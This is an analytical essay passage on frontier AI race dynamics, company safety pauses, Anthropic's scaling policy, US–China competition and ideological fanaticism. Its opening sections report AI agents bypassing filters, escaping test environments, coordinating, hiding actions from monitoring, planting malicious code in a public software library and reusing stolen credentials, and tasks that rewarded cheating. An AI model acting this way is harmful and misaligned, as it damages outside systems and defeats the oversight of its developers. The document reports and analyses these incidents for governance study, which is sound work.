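On 20 September another research model got past a filter and consulted an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person from a blog post. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop had failed and caused confusion. In August, OpenAI had told responders to pause activity that triggered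 its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is unclear whether this alert was that severe, but the delay suggests that the new procedures didn't yet work well under pressure.

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, this was its second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws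 affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. By then it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Anthropic's breaches and pauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It announced three break-ins on 30 July and later reported a fourth, from January, which it had found only in August. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

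In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised how the company had learned of the incidents. The earliest one Anthropic knew of at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months, and nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident strengthens this criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

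Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August.

Anthropic had also slowed down before the July disclosures. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than its systems could check them. It found problems in over 10% of the environments, including tasks that rewarded cheating. Around the same time, it began a security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside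 partners ran.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a longer lapse, in which filters against helping people make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in a risk report, but the filters are one of its central safeguards.

### How much care do the pauses show?

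These incidents are strong evidence of weak control. Both companies had monitoring that could have helped, failed to apply it fully to the tests that mattered, and learned of serious break-ins late. The incidents are weaker evidence that the companies disbelieve in catastrophic risk, since both write about it at length and OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Commercial pressure is harder to separate from weak control, because a company that produces training environments faster than it can check them has a control problem that commercial pressure probably caused.

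The pauses show that both companies take some care. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company has a lead of two to nine months that it can use to address misalignment, so 25 days would be about two-fifths of the shorter lead and less than a tenth of the longer one. But the pauses covered only part of OpenAI's work, and OpenAI used much of that time to repair containment. It may also have lost little ground to Anthropic by pausing, because Anthropic was holding back some of its own training that summer.

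Most of the pauses came after an accident, and OpenAI's first came after the victim had gone public. Anthropic's freeze in April is better evidence of care, because it came before any of the incidents became public. Even so, commercial interest also favored pausing. A model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, and better security protects trade secrets as well as the public. None of these cases shows what either company would do with a model that was safe enough to sell, very profitable, and possibly dangerous in a way that customers would never notice.

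The record supports the view that these leaders will stop for a visible accident, at least for a few weeks. That is useful if warning signs appear before a disaster and reach someone in time. It is much less useful if takeoff is fast, because a leader that needs nearly two months to act on a warning could develop several generations of systems before it reacts.

### Delay with a lead, and without one

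Anthropic has written down how its willingness to wait depends on its lead. Its original safety policy committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge with commitments that depend on competitors.

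The commitments that can require Anthropic to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI. For now, it asks whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The table lists the company's duties in each situation. The last row isn't in Anthropic's list of scenarios but follows from the rest of the policy.

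| Where competitors stand | What Anthropic commits to | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Matching or beating their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
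| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safety | Publishing its reasoning about risk, with extra approval if it relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too | No |

The last situation is probably the most dangerous, and Anthropic has not promised any delay there. However, if the danger across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose risks anyway, it has to publish how it compares with competitors, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to get regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and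 the officer in charge of the policy decide. These steps make a bad decision more visible and somewhat harder to take.

Uncertainty also counts against delay, because being ahead obliges Anthropic to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. It has not put a number on a "significant lead", and it judges for itself whether it has one. A company that wants to release a model therefore has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are close behind.

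Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The July 2026 version keeps the condition about the lead but adds that Anthropic can pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. This fits its conduct in 2026, when it attributed its pauses to failures of containment and training, not to the size of its lead. But others can't hold a company to a statement that it may pause. The July version also makes the trigger harder to reach, because Anthropic will not treat the model as highly capable if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant.

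The policy is close to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the top team takes as much precaution as its lead allows. Anthropic's version is somewhat better, because the company also lists protections that it expects to keep whatever others do, including its current defences against the misuse of models to make chemical and biological weapons. Beyond those protections, though, the company could become much less careful if a rival caught up, without breaking any promise. This strengthens the case for widening the lead of a company with such a policy, since extra months of lead could trigger a duty to delay.

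The change divided people who follow the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter on LessWrong objected that if the pledge had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that directly, and called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The commenter is right about the size of the change, but whether it makes the world less safe depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the old pledge and stopped.

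*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a drawback of the old pledge. If a model reached a danger threshold, Anthropic would have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that the model had reached it. A firm promise to stop can therefore make a company less honest about when stopping is necessary. The new policy weakens that incentive but gives Anthropic an incentive to underestimate its lead.

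### "Others would be worse"

Anthropic's main argument for the change is also an argument for staying in the race. In version 3.0, it argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would decide how fast everyone moved. More responsible companies could then no longer do useful safety research or help the public. The company also hopes to influence the rest of the industry by setting an example, solving technical problems and arguing for regulation.

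The events of 2026 give this some support. To study what had gone wrong, Anthropic trained a powerful model on 80 of its own flawed training environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems more than the company's ordinary models did. Few people outside a frontier company could have run that experiment. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins, so one leading company's openness improved safety at another within days. And OpenAI limited its release of Astra after Anthropic had restricted its release of Mythos, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons.

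The argument assumes that the developer making it is really more careful than those that would otherwise lead. The record doesn't show a large difference. Anthropic points out that each of its incidents involved a single copy of Claude that did not coordinate with others or hide evidence, and that the connection to the internet was already open. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and worked together. Those are meaningful differences in how the models behaved, but Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents and looked for them only after a competitor had disclosed its own.

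Any developer can also say that the others would be worse. Tan found this reasoning in public statements by the heads of three rival companies, and at most one of them can be right that his company is the safest. Even a sincere claim is only weak evidence, because each company knows its own good intentions far better than it knows anyone else's.

Another objection is that a careful company shortens everyone's lead by joining the race. Suppose company A is twelve months ahead and would spend a sixth of its lead, two months, on safety. A more careful company, C, joins and ends up either three months ahead of A or three months behind. If C gets ahead, it spends all three months on safety, one more than A would have. If it stays behind, A's lead falls to three months and A spends only two weeks on safety. On these numbers, joining increases the expected time spent on safety only if C has a better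 than 60% chance of getting ahead. If A would have spent four months on safety, joining reduces that time even if C gets ahead. A policy like Anthropic's could reduce it further, because three months may not count as a significant lead.

The natural reply is that the race is already crowded. If another company is three months behind A, then A's lead is short whether or not C joins, and a careful competitor does little to shorten it. This is a good reason for a careful company already at the frontier to stay there. It is a weaker defence of having joined, because some of the companies in the race today could once have made the same argument.

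Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would rather slow down together. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of doing so as soon as possible. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries. Company policies like Anthropic's can't easily provide that coordination. If every leading developer adopted such a policy and had strong safety measures, each would have to match the others' measures. But a single careless competitor near the frontier would release all the others from that obligation.

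## What changes if the leader is an authoritarian state?

Many people who want a longer US lead see China as the most important competitor, and its government answers to no independent court or opposition party. American companies are currently ahead, so the prospect of an authoritarian state taking the lead matters mainly as a reason for the United States to speed up or hold China back.

### The case for a democratic lead

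Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost every task, to let those who have it dominate those who don't. He warned that a dictator with that power could end all opposition at home and then impose his will abroad. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to compete fiercely and build a healthy lead. It could then use part of that lead for extra alignment work, and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

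In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he put the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that might use AI to seize power. He argued for denying it advanced chips, partly to give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. He also wanted limits on how democracies use AI against their own citizens.

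Both men argue that the leader in AI will gain decisive power, that an authoritarian government with that power would make its rule permanent, and that democracies should therefore widen their lead. The first claim holds only if takeoff is fast and the leader can defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities has plenty of bargaining power. Even if the first two claims are true, widening the lead is a good idea only if it lowers the total danger, including the danger from wars and accidents that the race might cause.

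### How AI could keep a dictatorship in power

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died and his successors quarrelled or relaxed, because soldiers and officials stopped obeying, or because the public revolted. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan stressed succession, noting that the Soviet Union and China became much less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died. He worried that new technology could remove this weakness, though he was thinking mostly of longer lifespans and biological tests of loyalty.

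AI could weaken all of these threats to a regime. A ruler could train a system on his goals and leave it in charge after his death. A government that uses AI for policing, censorship and administration needs fewer people who might refuse an order. AI could also read every message in the country and find the organisers of a protest before it starts. A general strike puts much less pressure on the government when machines do most of the work.

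*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that an institution could use AI to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly far longer. People forget and reinterpret what a founder wanted, but a computer can store an exact copy of an AI system in many places. An authoritarian regime could regularly compare its working systems with the stored copies and reset any that had drifted.

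This requires intent alignment, since a dictator would weaken his own position by using machines that don't obey him as secret police. It also requires that no outside power be strong enough to disrupt the regime. A dictatorship that controls only China would still face foreign competitors, ideas and possibly armies.

Caplan put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government would appear in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if it fell to one. These are guesses, but they count against any plan to put one country in charge of the world, and the 25% doesn't depend on which country that is. A dominant democracy would remove the outside competition that makes permanent tyranny unlikely, and everyone would then depend on it staying democratic.

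### Does a worse rival justify racing?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence and argues that they make racing a bad idea. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, couldn't tell how close the project was, or expected to win. If China hadn't noticed, there would be little reason to race. The project's enormous data centres and energy use would make it very hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would have to be so close that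 the United States had no spare months to work on safety, which was supposed to be a main benefit of leading. Spying adds a related problem, because China would keep pace if it could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

The same assumptions make it more likely that the developer loses control. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement. Control methods are most likely to fail then, because researchers would have little time to replace those that stopped working. Katzke and Futerman add that even a fully controlled superintelligence would give a few people enormous power inside the winning country.

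Suppose the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will race. But if the result of China building superintelligence would be, on average, less than half as bad as losing control, the United States should hold back.

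The 20% chance of a Chinese victory also isn't fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Suppose a US race cut that chance to 8% but added a 5% chance of a major war. With the 10% chance of losing control, the total chance of a bad outcome would be about 23%, which is worse than holding back even if all these outcomes are equally bad.

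Many advocates of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman consider it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table gives their illustrative payoffs for one of the two states.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
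| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. They think satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could be enough, partly because a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI work.

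The 11% figure depends heavily on the rival's character. If the United States thought Chinese dominance would be a catastrophe worth −50 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stayed the same, it would need to be about 86% sure that China was holding back before holding back itself. If a state that wants to rule the world values racing alone at 12, it will race even when it is certain that its rival has stopped, whatever inspections show. So cooperation is possible with a government that mainly wants to survive, however unpleasant it is at home, but much harder with one that wants to expand.

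In Roussel and colleagues' model, a trust dilemma is only one of four situations, and it arises only if both states fear catastrophe enough. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand superintelligence, but a government could believe that superintelligence would bring a military advantage without believing that it might lose control of the technology. Such a government would race to build it, and seems at least as realistic as a fully informed one.

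Verification may also get harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Katzke and Futerman concede that this, or training spread across many sites, would make control more difficult. An agreement might therefore only delay the problem by years. That delay could still be valuable, because advocates of a long lead say they want years for alignment research.

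### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that states may restrain each other without an agreement. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance, its rivals sabotage its AI project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks that spoil training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. No state tries because each expects this response.

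The leader's intentions make little difference to the threat its rivals face, because everyone is in danger if it loses control of its AI, and its rivals are at its mercy if it keeps control. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that governments have considered attacking a rival's programme before, as when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. To keep threats of such attacks stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

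In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his confidence in each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, it delays US development by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
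| If it does, the US backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works as described. They also imply about a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, a figure Delaney doesn't calculate. That is a very high chance of a direct confrontation between nuclear powers, though not every such confrontation would become a nuclear war.

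Delaney's reasons for doubt are mostly practical. No obvious event marks the point at which a project becomes intolerable, so the leader could advance gradually through slightly larger training runs. China might also fear retaliation, or see no need to attack because it expects to catch up by copying or stealing American models.

This makes widening the lead more dangerous. Stricter chip controls and better security against theft would lengthen the US lead but also take away China's hope of catching up. Delaney notes that people who favour deterrence might want American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China can see what they are doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Someone worried about terrorists stealing the models would want the highest level.

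Delaney finds it hard to imagine a US promise not to use its advantage against China that would still bind the US after it became dominant, since other countries could no longer put much pressure on it. One idea is to train US AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement AI without that rule. He thinks the US might not accept such a limit. A leader with excellent aims would face the same problem, because its rivals have to plan for whoever governs it next.

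If China were ahead, American threats of sabotage could likewise limit what its leaders did with their advantage, which no Chinese court could do. This is the proposal's most attractive feature for someone worried about an authoritarian leader. But the proposal would stop a careful Chinese project as well as a reckless one, and it relies on both governments judging each other's actions correctly in a crisis.

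### What do Chinese leaders want?

The evidence that the Chinese Communist Party wants to keep control of China is overwhelming, and AI that improves surveillance and censorship would help it do so. The evidence that it wants to use superintelligence to rule the world is much weaker. The party claims Taiwan and wants more influence abroad, and these ambitions could easily start a war, but they fall far short of world domination.

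China's public plans focus on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's *AI Plus* plan of August 2025 aimed for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and did not make superintelligence a goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that China shows little of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from US-associated actors. Some of those actors are technology companies with a commercial interest in the story.

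That is reasonable evidence against a national crash programme, but it can't rule out a secret one. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The roadmap is private, but the party could probably take control of whatever Alibaba built. China might also start racing because it believed the United States already was.

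Even if the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions are mostly domestic, AI could lock in its rule over 1.4 billion people, which would be a terrible outcome. A longer US lead wouldn't prevent this by itself. The United States would have to use its lead to coerce or overthrow the Chinese government, and the prospect of that would give Beijing its strongest reason to attack first.

The evidence on how careful China would be with AI is mixed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. The delegation may have doubted either the danger or the people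 describing it. Later that year, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Since then, the official language has changed. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in November 2026 that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Statements like these are easy to make. Much of what outsiders know about failures at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies' own disclosures and a free press, so the lack of similar stories from China doesn't show that Chinese developers are safer.

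It is also unclear whether the US government takes more care. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for alignment. The administration's job cuts in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including on safety. The case for a democratic lead therefore rests mainly on a democracy's aims and the constraints on its government.

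### How a US lead looks from outside

Chinese officials have reasons to worry about what the United States would do with overwhelming power, even if they don't think Americans are wicked. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" refers to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and its Communist Party lost power, and Katzke and Futerman cite the phrase as something that would make Chinese leaders fear for their security. Delaney adds that the United States has sometimes sought regime change when governments challenged its core interests.

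Other countries have their own complaints about American AI. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced new export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but that companies with headquarters in the US are exempt. A Malaysian company could reasonably conclude that the American lead is partly a lead over Malaysia. Australia, whose citizens can't vote for the officials who regulate OpenAI, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

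China presents itself as more open to shared rules than the United States. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation that might control or restrain AI, though he also called for care with its bad elements, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader, so China's position may reflect its place in the race more than its values.

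Some American writers also doubt that US leaders would use an AI advantage wisely. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes a path to war that starts with a terrorist using an AI agent to take down part of the US power grid. Commentators blame China, a rash president retaliates and the two countries escalate. The initial confusion is plausible, since Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it until OpenAI confessed. Two experts replied that Washington would probably wait for evidence, and one expected any retaliation to be limited. NonZero objects that this assumes a president who hires capable advisers and listens to them. Xi might not be calmer, because nationalist feeling in China could push him to respond.

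### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have started talking about these dangers. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Los Angeles Times attributes the change partly to both governments' alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities.

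At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China set up what the White House calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, along with a separate channel for serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement left out when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to reveal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

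According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The remark Rediff quotes from Xinhua is vaguer, so the two governments may understand the commitment differently.

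A working channel could help with the crisis NonZero describes, because China could quickly deny responsibility for an attack and offer evidence. It could also let a developer's government warn the other side that an AI had escaped. The channel wouldn't provide the inspections that Katzke and Futerman's agreement needs, and neither government has promised to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on limits.

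The dispute over chips continues alongside the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November export rules, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warmth towards Trump as a way to prevent further restrictions. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". This may not reassure Beijing much, since Trump has two years left in office.

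## What changes if an ideological faction is in control?

Rivals can deter or buy off a government that mainly wants to stay in power. An ideological faction is harder to bargain with, because it wants everyone else to live by its beliefs and may want some people dead. Such a faction doesn't have to control a government. A founder with most of the voting shares could run an AI company for a cause, and a dozen like-minded people on one key project could decide which values the most capable model learns.

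*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) lists only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, and the paper gives the most fanatical regimes almost no chance of catching up in AI. It describes China as authoritarian but pragmatic. A faction would more likely reach the frontier by capturing a country or company that is already there, or by stealing its models. Most fanatics who have ruled a country, including Lenin and Mao, took power through a coup or a revolution. Hitler entered government through parliament after a failed coup.

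A slower race probably hurts fanatics, because they drive out scientists, reject inconvenient evidence and quarrel with possible allies. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics". But Germany built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, because both regimes let their engineers think clearly about weapons. A faction that steals a finished AI model needs even less science of its own.

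### Three marks of fanaticism

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three traits. Fanatics are absolutely certain about facts and morals, usually because they treat a book, a party or a leader as infallible. They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". And they accept any means of winning, including mass violence. Each trait comes in degrees, and the most dangerous fanatics show all three strongly. A Nazi who isn't certain of his doctrine might still change his mind, and someone who hates a group but rejects violence does much less damage. Strong conviction alone isn't fanaticism. Martin Luther King, for example, held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

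These traits worsen a leader's aims and reduce its care and constraint. Hatred of an outgroup makes the aims bad. Certainty makes the leader a poor judge of risk, so it may be less careful with AI than it believes. Islamic State, for example, wasted resources on the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. Willingness to use any means makes the leader's promises almost worthless. Althaus and colleagues suggest that a fanatic's threats are more credible than its promises, because people it considers evil have little reason to expect it to keep a bargain with them. Nazi Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a non-aggression pact with it. An agreement with such a leader to slow down AI would need inspections that don't depend on trust.

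### How much killing have fanatics done?

Althaus and colleagues counted 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths, and they judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War. They then sorted the episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed about 253 million people, by regime and by motive.

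| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| *By regime* | | |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Other authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | | Under 3% |
| *By motive* | | |
| Fanatical actors, under any regime or none | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |

The count covers intentional killing, because intended deaths reveal more about what powerful people want than accidents do. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, since evidence suggests Stalin deliberately made it worse. It leaves out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, and the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million. Records are poor for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo, so the authors count all deaths in those cases, including those from hunger and disease. They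 say they aren't historians and remain unsure about many of their classifications.

The main result holds under most of these choices. Adding the Great Leap Forward as fanatical and the Indian famines as non-fanatical would lower the fanatical share from 69% to about 66%. The figure for democracies is more sensitive to them. Adding only the Indian famines, and counting Britain as a democracy that was to blame for them, would raise the democratic share from under 3% to at most about 13%.

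The death count is less useful for separating the effects of ideology from those of dictatorship, because most of the deaths involved both. Fanatical totalitarian regimes caused 138 million deaths, which is 90% of all deaths under totalitarian regimes and almost 80% of all deaths caused by fanatics. Althaus and colleagues argue that the ideology came first. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin called for a "war of extermination" in 1906. This is good evidence about those two men, but many people hold such views and never gain power. The distinction matters for AI because fanatics have so far needed a state to kill millions of people, and someone with an obedient superintelligence might not need one.

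### Liberal powers and plain conquerors

Readers objected that the study, by focusing on fanatics, plays down the harm done by everyone else. One pointed to Indonesia, where anti-communist purges in 1965 and 1966 killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence from Western powers. A co-author replied that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but that fanatical anti-communism drove the killing and liberal democracies had failed to live up to their own principles. Another reader noted that Marxists often excuse communist atrocities in the same way. The co-author answered that liberal states have to hide such crimes from their legislatures, and a free press and open archives can later expose them, whereas Leninism removes those checks by design.

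The two systems do differ in this way, but exposure can take decades. If a liberal government used a decisive strategic advantage to commit a comparable crime, its archives might not open until long after the result had become irreversible. The Indonesian case also suggests that a state can be fairly open at home and still act like a faction towards an enemy abroad.

Another reader cited the Mongol conquests, which didn't depend on seeing the enemy as evil, and argued that atrocities come mostly from imbalances of power. The author replied that such conquerors are less dangerous in the long run, because they can trade, compromise and reconsider, and have no reason to make anyone suffer forever. The author also doubted that imbalance causes war, since wars between states were relatively rare from about 1990 to 2015, when American dominance was greatest. On this view, the values of whoever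 holds power matter most. The reader answered that values can change, so spreading power out is safer.

In terms of *W*, the author worries about *v*, the leader's aims, and the reader about *h*, its lack of constraint. Both variables matter more as the lead grows. Spreading power out also has a drawback when one of the holders is a fanatic. If advanced AI favours defence, a faction with a small share of the world's power couldn't conquer its neighbours, but they couldn't stop what it did to its own people. North Korea already has this kind of protection, because it can threaten enormous damage to anyone who intervenes.

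### A survey about hell

Althaus and colleagues also tried to find out how many people would want their enemies to suffer forever. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and didn't badly contradict themselves on one pair of questions. A respondent counted as "consistent and concerning" after meeting three conditions:

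- agreeing, with at least 5 on a 7-point scale, that people should create hell if it doesn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever;
- choosing "Forever" for how long the most evil people should experience extreme, unbearable pain;
- answering that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The ranges were slightly lower, at 7–11% and 16–23%, when the first condition was agreeing that they would personally create a system of eternal pain for people who deserve it.

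These numbers are shaky. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the respondents, and those who remained still gave erratic answers. In Pakistan, where only 13% of respondents qualified, 51% of the qualifying group agreed with the statement about hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Everyone came from online panels that pay people to answer quickly, and the researchers suspect that some thought they were only being asked whether they disliked evil people. Wanting hell did correlate with sadism (a rank correlation of 0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), but only modestly.

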